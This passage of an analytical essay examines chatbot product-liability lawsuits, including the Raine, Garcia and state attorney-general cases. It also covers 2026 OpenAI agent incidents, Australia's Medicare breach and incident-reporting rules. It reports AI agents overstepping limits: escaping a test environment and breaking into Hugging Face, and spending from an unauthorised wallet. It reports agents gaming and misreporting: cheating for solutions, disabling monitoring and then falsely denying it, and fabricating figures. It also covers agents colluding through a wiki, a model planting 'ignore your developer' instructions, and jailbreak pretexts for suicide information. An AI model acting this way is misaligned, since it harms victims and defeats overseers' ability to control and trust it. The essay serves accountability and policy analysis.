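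Garcia's case ended before a court decided whether that works. Google and Character Technologies agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle lawsuits involving several underage users, including two teenagers who had died by suicide, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Conway's order therefore shows only that Garcia's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue.

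### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, on 11 April that year. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his mental state by late autumn, according to the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, drew him away from his family and offered to draft a note.

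The Raines bring claims for design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. They also sue under California's unfair competition law, for wrongful death, and on behalf of Adam's estate. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on suicide. The family alleges that in May 2024 the company replaced outright refusal with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the family's lawyers told TIME the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

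The new allegation is open to dispute. The plaintiffs acknowledge in their complaint that OpenAI still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. In its published rules of May 2024, OpenAI also told the model to encourage people to seek support. An outright refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling more alone, so a company could have reasons other than engagement for no longer requiring one.

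The Raines also point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. But if "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also rose tenfold, so the share of messages with self-harm language may hardly have changed. The figures can't show whether the February change or his worsening distress made him use ChatGPT more.

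OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI for joint handling (*Order Re*, 2026). Plaintiffs in seven of the 12 cases had asked for this and OpenAI supported them, but the Raines, the first family to sue OpenAI over a death, objected. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. No ruling is known on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused Adam's death.

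Of the eight lawsuits described in the original request, five involve deaths and only two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The oldest person who died was 48. Product liability law can therefore cover adults whom California's new chatbot law mostly leaves out.

### How sycophancy became a design choice

The Raines' lawyers list "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among five features that OpenAI allegedly designed to create psychological dependency. The others are persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and pressure to continue a conversation. These allegations help support the Raines' seven claims, none of which has "sycophancy" in its title.

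They argue that ChatGPT validated Adam's despair and that its GPT-4o model tended to validate users in general. They also argue that OpenAI chose this tendency because it kept people talking, and that the tendency helped cause Adam's death.

OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o was sycophantic when it withdrew an update, which is strong evidence that it was. But the company released that update two weeks after Adam died, so the admission is weak evidence about most of his conversations. Altman also said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. These included one from late March, which could have affected only Adam's last weeks.

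The evidence that OpenAI chose sycophancy is even weaker, because training on human feedback can produce it without anyone intending it, and the known internal dispute over flattery was about the April update. Internal documents might reveal an earlier decision.

Under strict liability, the Raines don't need to prove that decision. A car with bad brakes is defective whether or not the manufacturer intended it, and the same reasoning applies to a chatbot that validates suicidal thoughts. Proving intent would mainly help them win higher damages.

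The wording of this theory has spread between law firms. The Raines' lawyers write that Adam's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", but the predictable result of deliberate design choices. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, contains nearly the same sentence and keeps the words "This tragedy", although Brooks is alive. The November 2025 request to group the cases, filed by different firms, repeats the Raines' lawyers' list of five features word for word. The shared wording appears to come from other lawyers' filings rather than from newspapers.

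The lawyers also chose a poor source for that request's statement that human-like mannerisms are "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users". Their footnote cites a pilot study of chatbots meant to reduce the psychological burden on young cancer patients.

### How persistence became misuse

OpenAI attributed Adam's harm, wholly or partly, to the way he had used ChatGPT, which it called "misuse" and also described as unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable or improper, according to PC Gamer. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited users from bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. Defence lawyers routinely list every available argument in their answer to a lawsuit, so readers cannot tell from the list which ones OpenAI would emphasise at trial.

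In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, a jury can reduce the damages in proportion to the user's share of the fault. If the jury set damages at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, the company would pay $7 million.

OpenAI would struggle to prove that nobody could have foreseen Adam's use, since a company that prohibits a use has already thought of it. By OpenAI's own figure, 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million of the 700 million users it reported in August 2025.

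The argument about bypassing safeguards has some factual basis. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Adam got some answers by saying his questions were research for a story, and people who jailbreak chatbots also use fictional pretexts. But the newspaper also reported that ChatGPT itself had mentioned writing as a reason it could provide such information. It is harder to blame a user for evading a safeguard if the product suggested how to do it.

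Weak safeguards can also help the plaintiffs. Attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 argue that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A successful jailbreak can therefore support both the company's claim that the user was at fault and the plaintiffs' claim that the product was badly designed. Which claim is stronger depends partly on how much effort the jailbreak took and whether the company knew that people did it.

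### Testing both descriptions

Neither description fits all the published facts about Adam's conversations. The table leaves out the details of what he and ChatGPT wrote about methods.

| Reported fact | Sycophancy as a defect | Misuse by the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT validated Adam's hopeless thoughts | Fits | Does not explain it |
| He wanted someone to find out and stop him, but ChatGPT urged him to keep it from his family | Does not fit, since ChatGPT opposed his wish | Does not fit |
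| ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | Weakens the idea that it simply agreed with him | Supports the argument that he had warnings |
| OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm | Shows detection, not agreement | Weakens the argument that his use was unforeseeable |
| He said that some questions were for a story | Suggests a failure to refuse | Partly fits |

The label "sycophancy" fits the second row especially poorly, because a sycophantic chatbot, in the researchers' sense, would have gone along with Adam's wish for his family to intervene. The alleged behaviour is arguably worse than flattery, and a court could treat it as evidence of a dangerous design, but training a model to disagree with users more often might not fix it.

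Message counts can also mislead. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. The ratio does not necessarily mean that ChatGPT kept returning to the subject, because chatbots usually write much more than their users do and the word "suicide" also appears in the name of a crisis line. To interpret the ratio, one would need to know how many mentions were encouragement, referrals or neutral replies.

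OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals doesn't settle much either, because a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line in one reply and provide dangerous information in the next. Fortune notes that ChatGPT often didn't offer crisis resources, which is consistent with that count.

The most serious allegation, that ChatGPT provided such information, is best described as a failure of its safeguards, which OpenAI has admitted can weaken in long conversations. They could have failed without OpenAI planning to flatter Adam or Adam trying to bypass them. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how well this explanation fits them.

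### The lawsuits of 2026

By September 2026, people had filed at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). In a conversation between the psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026), Pierre counted "at least 10" by the end of 2025, but he included only suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies.

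The true increase was probably smaller than those figures suggest. Nine of the 12 cases Murphy grouped together have 2025 case numbers, and Garcia and five other families had also filed suits against Character Technologies. That makes at least 15 suits by the end of 2025, not counting those against other companies. One event can also produce several lawsuits, just as it can produce several entries in an incident database.

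The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, sued Google in March 2026. According to NPR, they allege that he developed a relationship with the Gemini chatbot, which encouraged him to commit acts of mass violence, and that he died by suicide in October 2025. Google responded that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

This response is closer to the usual defence of hallucinations than to OpenAI's argument about misuse, because it attributes the problem to the limits of the technology. Under product liability law, a product's imperfection does not by itself make it defective or excuse its maker. Google would still have to address whether a feasible change, such as ending certain conversations, would have made Gemini safer.

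Florida took a different approach in June 2026, when the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accused OpenAI and Altman of deceptive practices and creating a public nuisance. For the deception claim, the state can focus on whether OpenAI misled consumers about safety and does not have to prove that a design defect caused a particular death.

This approach lets Florida combine many kinds of failure. The state blames OpenAI for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide, humiliating professionals, weakening users' critical thinking and addicting children. It also objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT running a farm or managing a business did not disclose that it could hallucinate. A warning about errors helped OpenAI in Walters's defamation case, but Florida argues that the company's marketing gave consumers the opposite impression.

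In September a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the attorney general asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling on that request is known.

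Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states' lawyers coordinated the complaints and used long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

| Case | Main claims | Latest known status |
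|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Design defect, failure to warn | Settled, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Design defect, failure to warn, negligence | Grouped with other cases; no known ruling on the merits |
| Gavalas v. Google | Harm from a relationship with Gemini | No known ruling |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Deceptive practices, public nuisance | Back in state court, September 2026; injunction requested |
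| Eight other states v. OpenAI | Deceptive practices, children's data | Filed October 2026 |

The misuse defence works less well when the injured person never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, who had taken no part in his conversations with ChatGPT. Their estates are suing OpenAI separately. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate's case can continue in federal court alongside her estate's case in state court.

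In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Can a company blame the AI?

A company might also argue that an AI system acted on its own and that nobody at the company chose what it wrote. California's Assembly Bill (AB) 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm.

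Under AB 316, plaintiffs must still prove their claims, and companies may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame other people. OpenAI can therefore still make its main arguments in the Raine case, because it blamed Adam's use of ChatGPT, not an independent decision by ChatGPT.

The law matters more for the idea that a chatbot could share the blame, which is familiar from headlines in which one "admits" to harming someone. The company can't use that idea to escape responsibility in a California court, however reporters describe the chatbot.

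AB 316 may matter most for AI agents that take many steps without supervision, because a company could more plausibly argue that it never chose a particular step than that it never chose how its chatbot talks. The law would still let the company argue that nobody could have foreseen the step.

### From news to filings and back

Newspapers described Allan Brooks's and Jacob Irwin's delusions in the summer of 2025, and by November both men were suing OpenAI. The articles may have helped them find lawyers, but Tech Justice Law was already investigating that summer, so we can't conclude from the dates that coverage caused the lawsuits.

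Florida's complaint relies on reporting more openly. Its lawyers cite a *New Yorker* article, based on interviews with more than 100 people, to describe Altman's character. They also quote passages about money from the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They cite Ars Technica and *The Times of India* for those passages, so the evidence passed from one lawsuit to the other through the press, in less than a month.

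Florida also cites a BBC announcement for its claim that chatbots make errors in about 45% of answers about world events. In the study behind the announcement, that figure covers answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing, while about 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. The state's summary merges different failures, as many headlines about hallucination rates do. Public broadcasters ran the study, so news organisations produced the evidence as well as reporting it.

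Lawyers can also supply material to reporters. Before the Raines filed their amended complaint, a one-page summary titled *News Alert* (2025) promised "bombshell evidence" and announced that the legal theory had changed from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". TIME used the same phrase the next day and attributed it to the family's lawyers. The supposed bombshell came from policy documents that OpenAI had published, so journalists could have found it without a lawsuit.

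In October 2026 Tech Justice Law described the harm in its newest cases as "delusional spirals", a phrase familiar from news coverage in summer 2025. One case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The group alleges that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that is true, the chatbot introduced a harmful idea rather than agreeing with one, so "sycophancy" would not accurately describe how the conversations began.

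News coverage may also bring lawyers new clients. EdTech Law Center's web page for *Emma v. Google* (2026), a November lawsuit over a 13-year-old's use of Gemini on a school laptop, has a form for parents of injured children and another for journalists. A sympathetic article about one family could prompt others to contact the lawyers, leading to more lawsuits and more articles.

### Does the word matter in court?

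Most of these claims would probably have been brought under ordinary product law even without the label "sycophancy". Garcia sued six months before the word became famous, and her claims for design defect and failure to warn survived the motion to dismiss. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes the plaintiffs in several cases as applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) also describes traditional theories applied to new technology.

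The word "sycophancy" can still help plaintiffs prove those claims. Researchers began measuring sycophancy in 2022, and lawyers can use their papers to argue that a company knew or should have known about the danger. A shared label also helps lawyers present different conversations as examples of one defect, which supports handling the cases together.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update could support an argument that a less sycophantic design was feasible. California's evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence, but courts have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. Whether it would help the Raines depends on how closely the later version resembled the one Adam used.

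News coverage could also weaken future claims. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. When Adam began using it in 2024, few people had heard that chatbots tended to validate their users. As coverage makes this common knowledge, companies can argue that consumers should expect it. That argument would be less convincing if the user was a child, and plaintiffs could still try to prove that the design's risks outweighed its benefits.

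Judges and juries might also react to the word "sycophancy" because they already know it from the news. They could find a vivid account of a chatbot that flatters users more convincing than a technical explanation of unreliable refusals, even when the technical explanation fits better. This is plausible, but no jury verdict on sycophancy is known, and a verdict wouldn't necessarily show which words influenced the jurors.

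### Over-regulation or access to evidence?

Critics worry that lawsuits will lead to excessive restrictions. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) argues that other plaintiffs can use Florida's lawsuit as a model, and that lawmakers can take from it which "purported problems" with chatbots they might prohibit. Six weeks later, eight more states sued, which fits his prediction, although their shared lawyers may have planned the cases before his article appeared.

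These lawsuits also raise concerns about free speech. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, one commentator warns that without legal protection for chatbot output, a government could force chatbots to express only its preferred political views. A general power to punish harmful output could lead companies to block useful answers about politics, health or suicide prevention. A court order requiring age checks or reliable crisis referrals would carry much less of that risk than an order banning a subject.

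Making rules through lawsuits also raises a practical objection, which is that judges in nine states could impose conflicting requirements on the same product. Florida is asking a state judge to decide what safeguards OpenAI needs before developing new models, and that decision would be hard to confine to Florida. But lawsuits don't always lead to strict laws. NPR found that technology companies had helped write several state laws passed in 2026 that exempt most of the popular chatbots.

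The best argument for litigation is that courts can force companies to hand over evidence. OpenAI can't simply ignore a valid court order to produce its safety tests, as it can a reporter's question about them. The lawyers who asked to group the California cases expect to review terabytes of data and question company employees. Outsiders have few other ways to compel disclosure, because legislators dropped the part of California's new law that would have given researchers access to audit data.

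People can also learn what happens inside AI companies without a lawsuit. The New York Times reconstructed OpenAI's April 2025 decision from interviews with employees, and the Raines based their amended complaint on public documents. Lawsuits do not always make evidence public, because courts often seal sensitive records and companies can settle before trial. Garcia's settlement ended her case before a jury could examine how Character Technologies had designed and tested its app.

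## "Rogue" AI agents in 2026: the same process with a new label

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as browsing websites or running code, with little supervision. In 2026 several of OpenAI's agents entered computer systems without permission, and headlines called them "rogue". Like "hallucination" and "sycophancy", the word covers problems with different causes. This time, however, most of the facts came from OpenAI. The Australian government was one of the victims, so it did not depend on news coverage to learn what had happened.

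### Nineteen cases, four problems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and said the agents had mainly been trying to cheat by looking up solutions.

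OpenAI then set up a web page for such cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports 19 on the page by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. It was training the model behind the Hugging Face break-in during those months, so its investigators may have searched that period hardest. Cases also vary in size, and one covers 27 summaries into which a model had inserted instructions to ignore its developer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) calls these instructions "jailbreak-like", although no user was involved.

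Forlini's headline uses "rogue", but her article explains the researchers' term, "misalignment". A model is misaligned if it fails to follow instructions or does something its developer didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted. "Misalignment" therefore also groups different problems together, and the company used it before reporters replaced it with the more vivid "rogue".

| Problem | Example | Remedy that fits |
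|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a task beyond permission | An agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it | Reward stopping and asking; limit what agents can reach |
| Misreading an instruction | An agent treated an earlier request not to send messages as a reason to switch off security alerts | Clearer instructions; human approval for important steps |
| Ordinary security weakness | A flaw in a government website exposed non-public files | Repair the website; isolate agents under test |
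| False statements about what was done | An agent removed a monitoring tool and then denied it | Check activity logs instead of the agent's own account |

The wallet case was more than a simple misunderstanding, because the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, included the question of whether it had permission. The model then treated the wallet's details as free to use because they were public.

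Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whom Forlini quotes, suspects that automated grading encouraged such behaviour. If a scoring program doesn't detect that an agent cheated, it gives a reward anyway, and training makes cheating more likely. The tests that reward guessing over "I don't know" have a similar flaw. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for giving up, and the grader misses 90% of cheating. If a detected cheat scores zero, cheating on a task the agent can't solve honestly earns 0.9 points on average. Giving up would be the better choice only if the penalty for being caught exceeded 9 points, since 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

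OpenAI's data are consistent with this explanation. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. But grading can't explain everything. OpenAI also found that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, and that some adopted goals from others. It traced the messages to earlier training in which agents had learned to work together.

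The word "rogue" draws attention away from ordinary security. Many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told them the cause was "a combination" of models improving faster than expected and things the company could have done better internally.

False statements by agents can also look like hallucinations. In one case, a model couldn't find the company earnings it was asked for and made them up. This is closer to ChatGPT's faked results in Allan Brooks's case than to a hallucination, though a reader who saw only the invented figures would probably have called them one. Again, the best remedy is probably a separate check of what the program actually did.

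### "Rogue" or "over-persistent"?

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. One agent switched off alerts during a repair. The other removed a monitoring tool while moving a program, so that the result would match a reference version, and then told the user the tool was still there. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

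"Over-persistence" suggests that an agent tried too hard to finish its task, which developers could correct by changing its training. OpenAI had not yet justified calling the behaviour "benign", since it was still investigating the cause. Persistence may explain why an agent removed a tool, but it explains the denial less well.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, uses a similar frame. It describes the monitoring as a check on whether an agent is "properly interpreting the user's instructions", and recommends human approval for consequential actions. This advice is sensible for misread instructions but less relevant to the wallet, because the testers had given no instructions about it.

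Writers on AI safety have long used "rogue AI" for a hypothetical system that escapes human control and pursues its own ends. Calling an agent "rogue" therefore suggests that it disobeyed and that the remedy is to contain it or shut it down. But most of the agents in OpenAI's reports were still working on their assigned tasks. "Rogue" fits the Hugging Face case better, because some of those agents abandoned theirs and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The label can also be convenient for a company, much as a bank may blame a "rogue trader" for losses that its own controls should have prevented.

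News organisations used different words for the six cases OpenAI published on 16 September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) used "rogue". *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (CBS News, 2026) and *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (ABC News, 2026) used milder language.

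The October headlines differed more in substance. Reuters, in a story Deccan Chronicle ran as *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), wrote that the agents "weakened" the monitoring, while ABC News wrote that they "disabled" it. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* added that they "lied about it", though OpenAI had written that one agent "falsely claimed" not to have removed the tool. "Lied" has some basis, because the agent had considered whether to preserve the monitoring before removing it. But the word implies an intention to deceive, which nobody has established, and the plural makes one agent's denial sound like a pattern.

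Besides protecting its reputation, a company may avoid dramatic language because calling a model hard to contain also makes it sound powerful, so a warning can look like an advertisement. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that OpenAI kept an earlier report about a misaligned internal model off its official account because it feared the report would seem like self-promotional hype.

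### The Medicare portal

The case with the clearest political consequences happened in Australia, where an agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first three months from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
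|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
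| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a review |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations and announces plans for a regulator |

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public can report security problems. The company described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. A friendly security researcher might have written a similar email, though normally the researcher would have had permission, or at least a person would have been in charge. OpenAI added that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

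The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, not from newspapers. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) wrote in its *Terms of Reference* that the review followed "reporting from OpenAI". Officials were still concerned about publicity, and the released messages show them worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. According to Hollingworth's *Breached!* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already described the breach in a speech at the United Nations by the time the terms were published.

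PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* later called the incident "widely reported" and a "galvanising opportunity" to fix gaps. Political scientists describe focusing events in similar terms, but this case is unusual because the direct harm was small and officials had several days to prepare before the public found out.

The government was also already working on AI rules. The terms of reference mention the development of national AI standards, and *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) and *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (Grattan, 2026) both present the breach as support for what Albanese already wanted. On 11 August, a month before OpenAI's email, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, published guidance warning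 organisations that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale", and recommending measures such as scanning software for flaws (ASD, 2026). AI safety was on the agenda before the breach, which probably made legislation more urgent.

Officials used two vocabularies. The terms of reference mention "mis-aligned activity" and the third recommendation mentions "misaligned behaviour", both of which are phrases that researchers and companies use. In a press release on 10 November, the prime minister and three other ministers wrote that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" government websites, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). They may have taken "rogue" from the headlines, but the phrase was so common that its use is weak evidence of that. Grattan's unnamed government source compared the breach to science fiction.

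Calling the agent "rogue" did not lead the government to excuse OpenAI. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", comparing it to a gun whose owner is responsible for the danger. The review suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, when harm results. Under such a law, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company had told the agent to act as it did.

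The first remedy addressed a weakness that a human hacker could also have used. In late September the government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

The later plans go much further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct implications were minor. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over it.

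None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The third recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Bot Mutiny's headline that Australia will "require" incident reporting matches what ministers promised but goes further than the review's recommendation.

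### Who told the public first

In the chatbot cases, users and families usually knew about a failure before the company acknowledged it. Most of the 19 agent cases would have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed them, because they left traces only in its records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs.

But outsiders were first to publish two of the most prominent cases. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. In early September, Reuters reported that agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (summarised in MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had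 received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there. Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September and wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases. OpenAI published its new disclosure process 11 days later. The email to Australia went out within a week of the 5 September statement, four weeks after OpenAI's security team recorded the breach.

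This is better evidence of outside pressure than most of the chatbot cases offer, because OpenAI promised the standards in the same statement that responded to the exposure. Reporters and independent researchers share the credit. OpenAI may already have been becoming more open, since it had published a full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in in August. That could explain why it would eventually want a disclosure process, but not why it promised one that weekend.

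Under the new process, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve another organisation generally go on a slower track, so OpenAI sets no comparable deadline for a case like the Medicare breach. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders, but the company makes the final decision.

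Such disclosures could replace journalism as the main source for cases that nobody outside a company can see, but they are less likely to replace it as a check on the company. In one October report, OpenAI did not name the government website from which an agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Australians know how their government and OpenAI handled the Medicare breach because journalists obtained the email and Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. A company that discloses more can also appear more dangerous in databases built from news.

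The kind of victim mattered too. Megan Garcia had to campaign for a chatbot law after her son's death. The Australian government could investigate its own case and propose a law itself, and it did both within two months of learning about a breach that had injured nobody.

### Reporting by harm or by behaviour

Under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, companies' duties to report incidents depend mostly on how much harm occurred. The term is "critical safety incident" in SB 53 and "serious incident" in the AI Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both.

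| Rule | What it covers | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered models; deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Harm, with one category based on behaviour |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm, with one category based on the kind of event |
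| OpenAI's voluntary process | Misaligned behaviour, even if its significance is uncertain | Behaviour |
| Australia's third recommendation | "Misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", among others | Behaviour, but not yet a rule |

The deception category in California's SB 53 comes closest to covering the October monitoring cases. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke this. But the behaviour must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI did not consider the October cases among its most severe, so it could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report them. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably fall outside the law too.

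The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the kind. Serious cybersecurity breaches must be reported within five days. The Medicare breach might count if regulators considered it serious enough, but the German wiki is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a website full of agents' posts fits neither the security breach category nor the serious harm category. Yet regulators could have learned from the wiki that agents were communicating in ways their developer had not intended.

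Definitions based on harm are more practical because a company usually knows within days whether someone died, but may need months to work out why an agent misbehaved. OpenAI still could not explain the October cases when it published them. A rule that required companies to choose between "misread instruction" and "deception" before reporting would encourage them to guess. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm, which would also cover near misses. Companies could report the behaviour first and send logs and an explanation of the cause later.

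A deadline would still address only part of the delay in Australia. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least another 29 before it emailed Services Australia, and nine more before the prime minister's office heard about it. A deadline that runs from when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the 29 days. The 54 days depend on how closely companies monitor their agents, and the nine on how quickly officials recognise what they have received.
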